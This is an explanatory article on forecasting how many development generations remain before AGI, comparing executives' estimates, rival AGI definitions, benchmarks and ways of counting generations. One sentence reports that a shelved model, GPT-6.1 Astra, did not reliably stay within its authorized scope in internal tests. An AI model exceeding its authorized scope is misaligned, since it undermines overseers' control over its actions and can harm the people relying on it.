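# How many development generations remain before artificial general intelligence, and how to estimate it

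## The question, and the answers given in generations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree on the exact threshold, which explains much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Most forecasters answer with a year. Some heads of AI companies instead estimate how many generations of chips or versions of the leading models remain, or how much of the needed progress the field has already made. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, put the distance at "two to five generations" in a December 2024 podcast interview with Nilay Patel, *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*.

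Counting in generations is appealing because progress in AI depends on things that arrive in discrete steps, and someone who builds them may know more about the next two steps than about the next six years. But the count is of little use unless the listener also knows what a generation is, how long it lasts, how much it adds, and what the last one must be able to do. Most claims leave out at least two of these.

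"General-purpose AI" has two meanings. In the European Union's AI Act, and in the International AI Safety Report that a panel of scientists writes for governments, it means broadly usable models of the kind already on sale, where one system can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions. By that definition, zero generations remain. Other people use the phrase to mean AGI, and Suleyman came close to doing so when he told Patel that AGI is "a general-purpose learning system" that does well in every environment where people can. The number of remaining generations needs estimating only for AGI.

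### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and making one means finding good values for them. The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, the model predicts each next fragment, and after every batch an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described this in lay terms in a 2024 podcast (machine transcript on Metacast). He said the computers run day and night for about six months while the engineers watch a measure of error called the loss, and they stop when it falls far enough. The result is a raw model that has learned a great deal, some of it dangerous, and its makers have to test it to find out what it has learned.

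Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful behavior more likely. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the sequence to Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* as pretraining a new base model, then having it practice solving problems in many contexts, and finally training it on behavior and usability. Mathematics and programming came first because practice works best where a computer can check the answer, and a poem is much harder to grade. Brockman also argued that the benefits of the stages multiply, because a better base model learns faster from its mistakes and needs to make fewer of them.

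Developers measure the effort that goes into a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform). FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed, and people often confuse the two. For example, the published text of Suleyman's 2024 interview describes the 10²⁷ figure for a training run as a speed, when it must be a total.

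Suleyman expected only three or four laboratories to have the resources for single runs of 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One chip would need about 32,000 years for such a run, and a hundred thousand chips would need 116 days. A developer who wants more training compute therefore needs more chips, faster chips or a longer run, and runs may not be able to get much longer. In a conversation about AI in 2040 published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of computing power, one speaker pointed out that the longest runs already last a few months and that longer runs had supplied a big part of the recent growth in training compute. The speaker expected that growth, about fivefold a year, to slow.

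Numbers of this size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A better reason to use them is that models tend to improve fairly predictably as their size, data and computing power multiply. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. In a second Decoder interview in June 2026, The Verge's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, Suleyman described the pattern as "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly similar gain on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. By his account, developers have applied a trillion times more compute over 15 years to essentially the same general-purpose architecture. That is 12 orders of magnitude, or an average increase of about 6.3 times a year.

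If each tenfold step brings a similar gain, counting the steps still to come is a natural way to estimate how far away AGI is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a widely read 2024 essay on such a count. The weakness of this method is that a straight line on a benchmark doesn't show what level would count as AGI, so knowing the slope isn't enough to work out how many steps remain.

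### Why the steps come in lumps

Chips are the clearest example of an input that arrives in large steps. Nvidia, the main supplier, releases a new design every so often, and a laboratory that wants the extra speed has to wait for it and then install tens of thousands of the new chips. Data centers also grow in large steps. Suleyman told Patel that every further order of magnitude is "a phenomenal piece of physical infrastructure", drawing hundreds of megawatts and soon gigawatts. Spending therefore jumps too. In July 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the cost of some models then in training at close to $1 billion, as reported in ITPro's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt rejects claims AI scaling has peaked*, and he expected runs of $10 billion and even $100 billion by about 2027.

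Models come in steps because pretraining does. Brockman described OpenAI's next model, internally named Spud, as a new base with perhaps two years of research in it. Suleyman's team sorts models into "weight classes" by compute and holds that comparing a model with one ten times its size makes no sense. In June 2024, in a clip that Digital Trends quoted, he said that getting models to follow instructions and act consistently in unfamiliar settings would take two orders of magnitude more training compute, "not GPT-5 but more like GPT-6-scale models", in about two years. He was treating each whole number in a GPT model's name as a factor of ten in training compute.

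"Generation" can mean a new chip design, a new named model or a tenfold increase in compute, and these do not occur at the same rate. A company can release three models on one kind of chip, or increase its compute tenfold by buying ten times as many of the same chip.

Brockman doubts that any one release matters much. He told Kantrowitz that progress comes in leaps but is also continuous, with every small update bringing some improvement. But he also said that around December 2025, new models went from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. If that is right, a minor version can bring a larger practical change than a major one, and a forecaster who counts only major versions would miss it.

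### Current hardware, or two to five generations more

The exchange that popularized this way of talking began on Reddit on October 31, 2024, when OpenAI's leaders took questions from the public. One user asked whether AGI was achievable with known hardware or would "take something entirely different". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "We believe it is achievable with current hardware" (AIwire, 2024).

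Altman gave no date, probability or definition. Victor Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, called the claim "largely meaningless", since people still dispute what AGI is. That is a little harsh, because Altman was asked to choose between known machines and a wholly new kind, and he picked the known machines. His answer still excludes very little. It would hold even if AGI required a data center with fifty times as many of the same chips, or a better algorithm that nobody finds until 2040.

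Patel put Altman's claim to Suleyman a few weeks later. Suleyman asked what current hardware meant, and Patel said within one or two generations of what existed then. Suleyman answered that it could not be done on Nvidia's GB200, the company's newest data-center product at the time, but that it would be "plausible at some point in the next two to five generations". He said each generation now takes 18 to 24 months. He thought "within the next five to seven years", though he would not call it highly probable within two, and added that five generations could mean up to ten years.

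Suleyman's figures imply a wider range than the five to seven years he put forward. Two generations of 18 months take 3 years and five generations of 24 months take 10, which gives a range from December 2027 to December 2034. His narrower range is consistent with the midpoint of his figures, three and a half generations of 21 months, which comes to just over 6 years. But it excludes his low figure of two generations, which would take only 4 years even at the slowest pace he allowed.

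Suleyman had offered a rough range, which the press turned into forecasts with differing numbers. Patel summed up the answer as "between two and 10" years, although no combination of Suleyman's figures gives two. Suleyman replied that the uncertainty was so high that any categorical declaration felt "ungrounded". Windows Central reported a prediction of AGI within seven years, and The Verge's *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree* led with the possibility of ten.

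The disagreement in the headline is also smaller than it looks. Patel's definition of current hardware included hardware up to two generations ahead, and Suleyman's range started at two. At two generations, the two men could both be right, and Suleyman finished by saying that he agreed with the sentiment. They differ over the GB200 itself, and perhaps over what AGI is. Suleyman included physical labor in his definition and said that much of his skepticism came from robotics. Altman was moving toward a less demanding definition. At a New York Times event that December, he said AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". Patel also noted that, according to press reports, OpenAI could leave its agreement with Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, once it achieved AGI, which gave Altman a reason to set the bar low.

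Suleyman also did not say where the count of "two to five generations" starts. If the GB200 is generation zero, the earliest generation that could bring AGI is its second successor. If the count starts from the chips that filled data centers in 2024, the GB200 is already the first generation, and every date is 18 to 24 months earlier. He also did not say how much each generation of chips contributes. A new chip is faster, but the training run also depends on how many chips the company buys and how good its algorithms have become. Without figures for the gain per generation and the remaining gap to AGI, nobody can check the estimate.

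Suleyman has since changed both the target and the unit. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called human-level performance at most tasks "quite likely in the next five years" and did not count generations. By June 2026 he took AGI to mean a system as good as most people at most things, a lower bar than performing well in every human-level environment. He now spoke of "the next three orders of magnitude of compute" over the next three years, which he expected to bring a very long climb. Asked whether large language models were the path to AGI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people), he also said that "a couple more big breakthroughs" were probably necessary, but did not say for which.

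Three orders of magnitude in three years means tenfold growth every year, a rate that Suleyman never stated. His June 2024 forecast of two orders of magnitude in about two years assumed the same pace. That is faster than the past growth he described, which averages 6.3 times a year, and twice the fivefold rate that the Epoch AI speaker expected to decline. At a steady five times a year, three orders of magnitude would take 4.3 years, more than a year longer than he forecast. He may have meant total compute rather than the largest single training run, in which case the comparison is loose.

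### Turns of the crank

Schmidt gave his answer on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, in an episode that *Former Google CEO AI Warning* (Kara Sherrer, 2024) dates to November 14, 2024. He said the large models would go through "two or three more turns of the crank" within five years. He added that each turn seemed to multiply capability by two, three or four, and that altogether the systems would become 50 or 100 times more powerful.

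These figures are inconsistent. Two turns at a factor of two give 4, and three turns at a factor of four give 64. Reaching 100 would take a factor of about 4.6 per turn over three turns, or ten per turn over two. Schmidt was speaking off the cuff and the total was probably a flourish, but a listener who remembers only "100 times" will remember more than his premises allow. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to be four times as capable, because capability, unlike compute, has no natural zero or unit, so somebody would first have to define a scale for it.

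Two or three turns in five years means 20 to 30 months each, a sensible length and a little slower than Suleyman's chip generations. But Schmidt never counts the turns to AGI. He thought it unlikely that AGI would arrive on a particular day, and expected waves of improvement field by field, with better writers, then better scientists. People sometimes cite him as though he had put AGI two or three turns away, but he was only describing how far the models would move in five years.

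Schmidt was speaking at a time of doubt about scaling. The press reported that month that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from their next models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of the field, wrote that scaling was running out and that progress at the same rate all the way to AGI was "a fantasy", as ITPro reported. Schmidt agreed that the scaling laws would stop one day but saw no evidence that they had begun to. On Marcus's view, no number of generations that only add scale will reach AGI, because it needs a new idea that more computing power can't supply. Suleyman was still describing a steady climb nineteen months later, which counts against the claim that scaling had already run out in 2024. But he also spoke of a "couple more big breakthroughs", which partly concedes Marcus's other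 point, that new ideas are needed.

### Seventy to eighty percent of the way

Brockman gave no estimate in generations. In spring 2026, Kantrowitz asked him whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that AGI had already been achieved. Brockman said that the question was debatable, that today's models are "very jagged" (superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that any person finds easy), and that by his own definition he was "70-80% there". He thought it was extremely clear that AGI would come within the next couple of years. He expected it to still be jagged but to handle almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer.

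Brockman's target is narrower than Suleyman's of 2024, since it leaves out physical work, and it is also more concrete. But his percentage can be converted into years only if one knows when progress began and whether its pace is steady. If it began with OpenAI's founding in December 2015 and has been steady, the first 70 to 80% took a little over 10 years and the rest needs another 2.6 to 4.4. If it began with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of mid-2020, the rest needs only 1.5 to 2.5 years. The second range fits Brockman's "couple of years" and the first mostly does not, but his remark gives no reason to prefer either starting point. Steady progress is also a doubtful assumption, given his own account of models that jumped from 20% of tasks to 80% in a single round of releases. The last 20% could take one more such round. It could also contain the tasks on which every approach so far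 has failed, in which case the 80% is no guide to the time remaining.

### What each claim commits its author to

The dates below count from the month in which each man spoke.

| Claim | Target | Unit | Probability | Date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, June 2024 | Models that act consistently in new settings; short of AGI | Orders of magnitude, GPT numbers | None | About June 2026 | A test of "consistently" |
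| Altman, October 2024 | AGI, with no definition | None | None | None | Definition, date, number of chips |
| Schmidt, November 2024 | Models 50 to 100 times "more powerful" | Turns of the crank | None | November 2029 | A finish line; a scale for capability |
| Suleyman, December 2024 | Good performance in all human-level environments, physical labor included | Chip generations of 18 to 24 months | "Plausible" | December 2027 to December 2034 | Gain per generation; size of the gap; starting chip |
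| Brockman, spring 2026 | Almost any intellectual task at a computer | Share of the road | "Extremely clear" | About spring 2028 | Starting point; what the last 20 to 30% contains |
| Suleyman, June 2026 | Human parity on many more tasks | Orders of magnitude, one a year | "Probably" | About June 2029 | Which breakthroughs, and when |

The column for probability has no number in it. "Plausible" might mean 20% or 70%, and a forecaster who says it can claim success either way. Only Suleyman's first claim has fallen due, and Brockman's account of coding agents in 2026 speaks in its favor, but without an agreed test nobody can mark it right or wrong. His "two to five generations" is in better shape than most of the others, because it has a unit with a stated length and so at least produces dates. None of these men, however, shows how he got from the abilities of present systems to the number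 of steps left. An estimate that others can check has to supply that part, and the work falls into six steps:

1. Finish line: say what a system must be able to do to count as AGI, and how well.
2. Unit: say whether a generation is a chip, a named model, a factor of ten in compute or a fixed gain in measured ability.
3. Gap: measure the distance from today's best systems to the finish line in that unit, by more than one method.
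4. Dates: multiply by the length of a generation, allowing for that length to change.
5. Uncertainty: give a range with probabilities, including the chance that no number of such steps is enough.
6. Tests: name in advance the results that would show the estimate to be too short or too long.

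## Choosing the finish line

In September 2026, people judging the same model disagreed about whether zero or several generations remained before AGI. OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Greg Brockman ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He also expected that in a couple of years people would date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

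When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the contract, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would originally have stopped when it reached AGI, but an amendment of April 27, 2026 keeps them running through 2030 regardless of technological progress. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), OpenAI has used three tests of AGI: economically valuable work in its charter, a reported $100 billion in profit in the 2023 Microsoft contract, and Brockman's own judgment at the launch. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that falls well short of the charter's test, so passing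 one of these tests is weak evidence of passing another.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6 without defining AGI. Within hours, Gary Marcus called this an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester, which recounts the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, sided with Huang, using a definition its analysts had published in August 2025. They define AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Their lowest stage, "competent" AGI, works within a specific domain under close supervision, and they think GPT-6 Astra just meets it. They deserve credit for publishing the criteria a year in advance, but the bar is low, since a system that needs close supervision in one domain is hard to call general. The analysts also concede that Astra loses whatever it learns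 in a session when the session ends. The AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient, partly because it could find no comparable tests of Astra for some abilities, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026).

Researchers who worked on general intelligence long before AI companies adopted the term disagree just as widely. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) spoke to several people in the field. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

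These positions give quite different counts. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, no generations have remained since at least 2023, and by Forrester's, none have remained since September 2026. In December 2024, Suleyman estimated two to five chip generations for a goal that included physical labor. By September 2026, 21 months later, about one of his generations had passed, leaving one to four. All of these people could agree on exactly what Astra can do and still give those answers.

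### Why a record score did not settle it

The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It places a model in game-like environments with no instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where, according to Diario TI, the model can keep notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions.

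Both numbers are legitimate. The lower one compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and the higher one shows what this model can do with software suited to it. If a forecaster had set "90% on ARC-AGI-3" as a finish line without naming the setup, people could now dispute whether it had been reached. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called the result "a meaningful step change". Even so, the foundation does not regard a saturated benchmark as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

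### What the main definitions require

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into breadth and autonomy, and finds that Astra has improved mainly in autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. On AutomationBench, which tests automation of multi-step workflows, it scored 41.4%. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures don't show whether Astra outperforms people, but a model that fails more than half of such workflows doesn't seem able to take over most work. OpenAI's own GDPval test, with tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer to the charter's definition. Tech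 Trenches points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra at launch, although a high score on these one-shot tasks would not have proved AGI either.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework classifies systems by how broad their abilities are and how well they perform, with autonomy as a further dimension, instead of setting a single threshold. It can therefore distinguish a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, from the first language models, which were general but not very good. A yes-or-no definition handles such cases badly. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes DeepMind's current approach as a cognitive profile. It contrasts this approach with the priorities of François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests and cares about learning efficiency, and Anthropic, which is interested in how far AI speeds up research. A profile is more informative than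 a yes-or-no answer, but it cannot serve as a finish line until somebody sets a minimum for each ability.

Surveys of researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term that has had more than one meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, uses two definitions. In the summary, HLMI means machines that outperform humans at every task. In the chapter on definitions, it means systems that can practice most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. A machine that failed to outperform humans at a single trade could still meet the second definition, but not the first. The review also lists a more demanding target, "top human-expert dominating AI", which must match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

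Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, uses concrete criteria to define a weak and a strong version of AGI so that somebody can eventually judge whether each forecast was right. Sarma and colleagues point out that these criteria narrow the definition of AGI and make it easier to meet, so the resulting dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. This is a reason to report the criteria beside the date rather than to prefer vague questions.

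Other forecasters set the finish line at the point where AI takes over AI research, because progress might then accelerate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is more definite because it leaves out most of the economy, but only the company can observe it, and even the company would have to guess, because no company actually faces that choice. No AI system has yet developed its own successor without people, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*.

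| Target | Work covered | Human standard | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Better than humans; which humans is open | Nobody, until someone lists the work |
| DeepMind's levels | Breadth and performance, with autonomy as a further dimension | Depends on the level | Anyone, once someone has chosen the tests |
| HLMI, "professions" wording | Most professions | A typical human | Employers, job by job |
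| HLMI, "every task" wording | Every task | Better than humans | Critics, who need only one exception |
| Top human-expert dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best professionals | Experts in each field |
| Metaculus questions | A fixed set of criteria | Set by the question | Anyone, by design |
| SAR | AI research | The best researchers, without AI | The developer |

By November 2026, some people were announcing superintelligence rather than AGI. Elon Musk said on November 22 that it had arrived, in a thread about a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a critic of language models, replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).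 The proof is uncertain, since Outlook India describes the hypothesis as unsolved and the advance as an improved bound on a related quantity. But even a correct proof would not answer LeCun's objection, because Musk was judging AI by its most impressive result, while LeCun was asking whether it had the basic abilities most people have.

### Capability, deployment and effect on society

Two forecasters can also share a definition and still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely in products and workflows; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

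The gaps between these events can be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across the sector. Electricity may be a poor guide, because software spreads faster and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, in a 2023 survey the median date for the full automation of labor was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. The wording of the question probably accounts for some of that gap. A count of chip or model generations can at best estimate when a capable system will first exist, not how quickly hospitals and law firms will adopt it.

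Sam Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have an AGI internally by the end of 2026 concerns the first of these events, which is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Huxiu lists "by the end of the year" as one of three different answers OpenAI's executives have given about their progress. Altman does not appear to have declared success since. OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, discusses superintelligence and proposes safety thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but does not announce AGI. The next day Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports no declaration of AGI there either. If he declares it before the year ends, outsiders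 will have no agreed way to check.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to make the distance measurable. Marcus and Eric Schmidt, who disagreed about scaling in 2024, are among its 33 authors. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and tests for it much as psychologists test people.

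Hendrycks and colleagues started with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results by looking for abilities that tend to rise and fall together. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that they left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell. They defined ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. The sum is the AGI score, and 100% means AGI.

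| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
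| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, improving in seven domains and staying the same in the other three. The only domain where GPT-5 scored zero is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. A typical test is whether the model can name a person it met yesterday. Both models also scored zero on one part of memory retrieval, not making things up, which is worth 4 of that domain's 10 points.

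Each domain's score is also capped. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so Astra's 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, could not add a point. The cap follows from a definition concerned with what an educated adult can do. The paper also states that its score measures neither economic value nor physical skill and does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore reach 100% and fail the charter's test of most economically valuable work. It could perhaps also do most such work while scoring below 100%, if well-kept notes made up for its missing memory.

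Critics object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain new information between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however quickly it thinks. Under the plain average, such a system can still reach 90%. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero, as it would for GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a range of averages that vary in how much they let strengths make up for weaknesses, and gives GPT-5 about 24%. (That calculation starts from 58% for GPT-5, a figure that still circulates, but the current version of the AGI score gives 57%.) Because the total depends so heavily on the averaging method, the profile of ten separate scores is more trustworthy.

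The score still has an advantage over most definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates it highly because the ten domains come from an existing theory, and nobody can drop inconvenient domains after seeing a model's results without announcing a revision. But the score's creators chose the weights and how to adapt the tests, and they need to disclose those choices.

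The score lacks recent data. On Hendrycks and colleagues' own website, only GPT-4 and GPT-5 had scores in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relies on the 2025 figures. No published score for Astra or any other 2026 model has turned up, although anyone may run the tests. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. That forecast has a threshold and a date, but it can be checked only if someone keeps scoring the models.

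### Writing a criterion that can be checked

A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. It must specify six things: the tasks, the reliability, the cost, the autonomy, the judge and the deadline. Reliability is easy to forget and makes a large difference. In Huxiu's example, a model that can work alone for 12 hours at a required success rate of 50% manages only 70 minutes, about a tenth as long, when the required rate is 80%. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* quotes a stricter definition of AGI as the point where "you can trust the output without checking".

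Cost matters because an AI that needs $50,000 of computing to do a $2,000 job can do the work but won't replace anyone. The autonomy requirement has to cover the software around the model as well as human help, as Astra's two ARC scores show. The judge should have no financial stake in the answer, which rules out Brockman and Huang.

The example below turns the charter's idea of AGI into a forecasting question with a checkable answer. Its numbers are illustrative, and a forecaster who defines AGI differently should change them.

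| Element | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which work, and who picks it | 400 week-long assignments, drawn at random from 40 occupations that people do at a computer, and secret until the test |
| Reliability | How often, and how well | Clients accept at least 80% without corrections, and no smaller a share than for experienced professionals |
| Cost | The most it may spend | No more than the professional's fee, computing included |
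| Autonomy | What help it may have | One written brief, then none; the same software rules for every developer |
| Judge | Who decides | Specialists who do not know which work is the AI's, and whom no AI company pays |
| Deadline | The last date, and what happens without a test | December 31, 2029; if nobody runs the test, the question is void |

This criterion covers only work done at a computer, so a system could meet it and still be unable to drive LeCun's car. A forecaster who counts physical work as part of AGI needs a second criterion for that work, and probably a separate, larger estimate of the generations remaining.

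## Choosing what counts as a generation and measuring what one adds

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two models are two generations apart by name. The table shows the same 42 months in other units. Two of the counts rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks.

| Unit | Generations from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | Basis of the count |
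|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold increase in training compute | 1.2 | The largest runs growing fivefold a year |
| Chip design | 1.8 to 2.3 | Suleyman's 18 to 24 months each |
| Named model, whole numbers only | 2 | GPT-5 and GPT-6 |
| Gain of 10 ECI points | 4.1 | A rise from 125.8 to 167 |
| Named model, decimals included | At least 7 | GPT-4.5, 5, 5.2, 5.3, 5.5, 5.6 and 6 |
| New record on the ECI | At least 17 | Changes of lead from February 2024 to June 2026 alone |

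Someone who puts AGI "two generations" away could therefore mean about fourteen weeks if each new record counts as a generation, or nearly six years if a generation is a hundredfold increase in compute.

### The case for and against each unit

Chip designs are the easiest unit to follow from outside. Nvidia announces them in advance, and they limit the size of training runs. But a new chip only gives a company the option of training a larger model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies had too little computing power around the time of GPT-5 to enlarge pretraining while also serving users and running experiments, and too little of what they had was in one place. A forecaster who counted chip designs would have expected a bigger model than the companies chose to build.

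Training compute is a physical quantity, and scaling laws connect it to a model's performance. The hundredfold step comes from OpenAI's early models, each of which used very roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. (Suleyman's rule of one GPT number per factor of ten gives a much smaller step.) The pattern ended with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to time pressure. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI could improve a smaller model quickly through post-training, the stages after pretraining. Doing the same with a larger model would have taken more experiments and more high-quality data than OpenAI had time for. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on most tests, although it counts as a step backward when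 generations are measured by compute.

Model names are a convenient way to count generations because every release has a date and is widely noticed, but the company picks the names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model as "a new generation of intelligence", which is as much a marketing decision as a measurement. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 in its cheaper Sol version but shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report. GPT-6.2 came out in both versions in November. A count of Astra releases therefore goes from 6 to 6.2 and leaves out a model that OpenAI built.

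Anthropic's names have the opposite problem, because two of them refer to one model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. He also reports that the released model is a variant of what Anthropic calls Model 3, and that the company already uses a Model 4 internally. The generation on sale can therefore be one behind the newest, and forecasters need to specify which one they start from.

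Counting records avoids that problem, because a company can't set a record just by choosing a name. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of lead since February 2024 and a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, after GPT-4's, was held by OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and lasted a little over three months according to Epoch AI. But the number of records depends on the number of competitors as well as on progress. If four companies overtake each other by one point every month, they set twelve records a year, but the frontier advances no further than if one company set a single record by improving its model by 12 points every January.

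Some records may also be statistical noise. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out three months later, scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have been better than o1.

A fixed gain in measured capability, such as 10 ECI points, is the best of these units for measuring a gap. It does not depend on model names, the number of competitors, or whether the gain came from more compute or better training. Its weakness is that the estimate then depends entirely on the capability measure.

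### How Epoch AI puts different models on one scale

No single benchmark covers the whole period. The tests that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 are too easy for today's models, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many of today's tests. Epoch AI solves this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have taken different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, traces the approach to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Ho and colleagues.

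The method assumes that each model has one ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The fit gives a benchmark a high difficulty if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, so nobody has to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other models took some of each.

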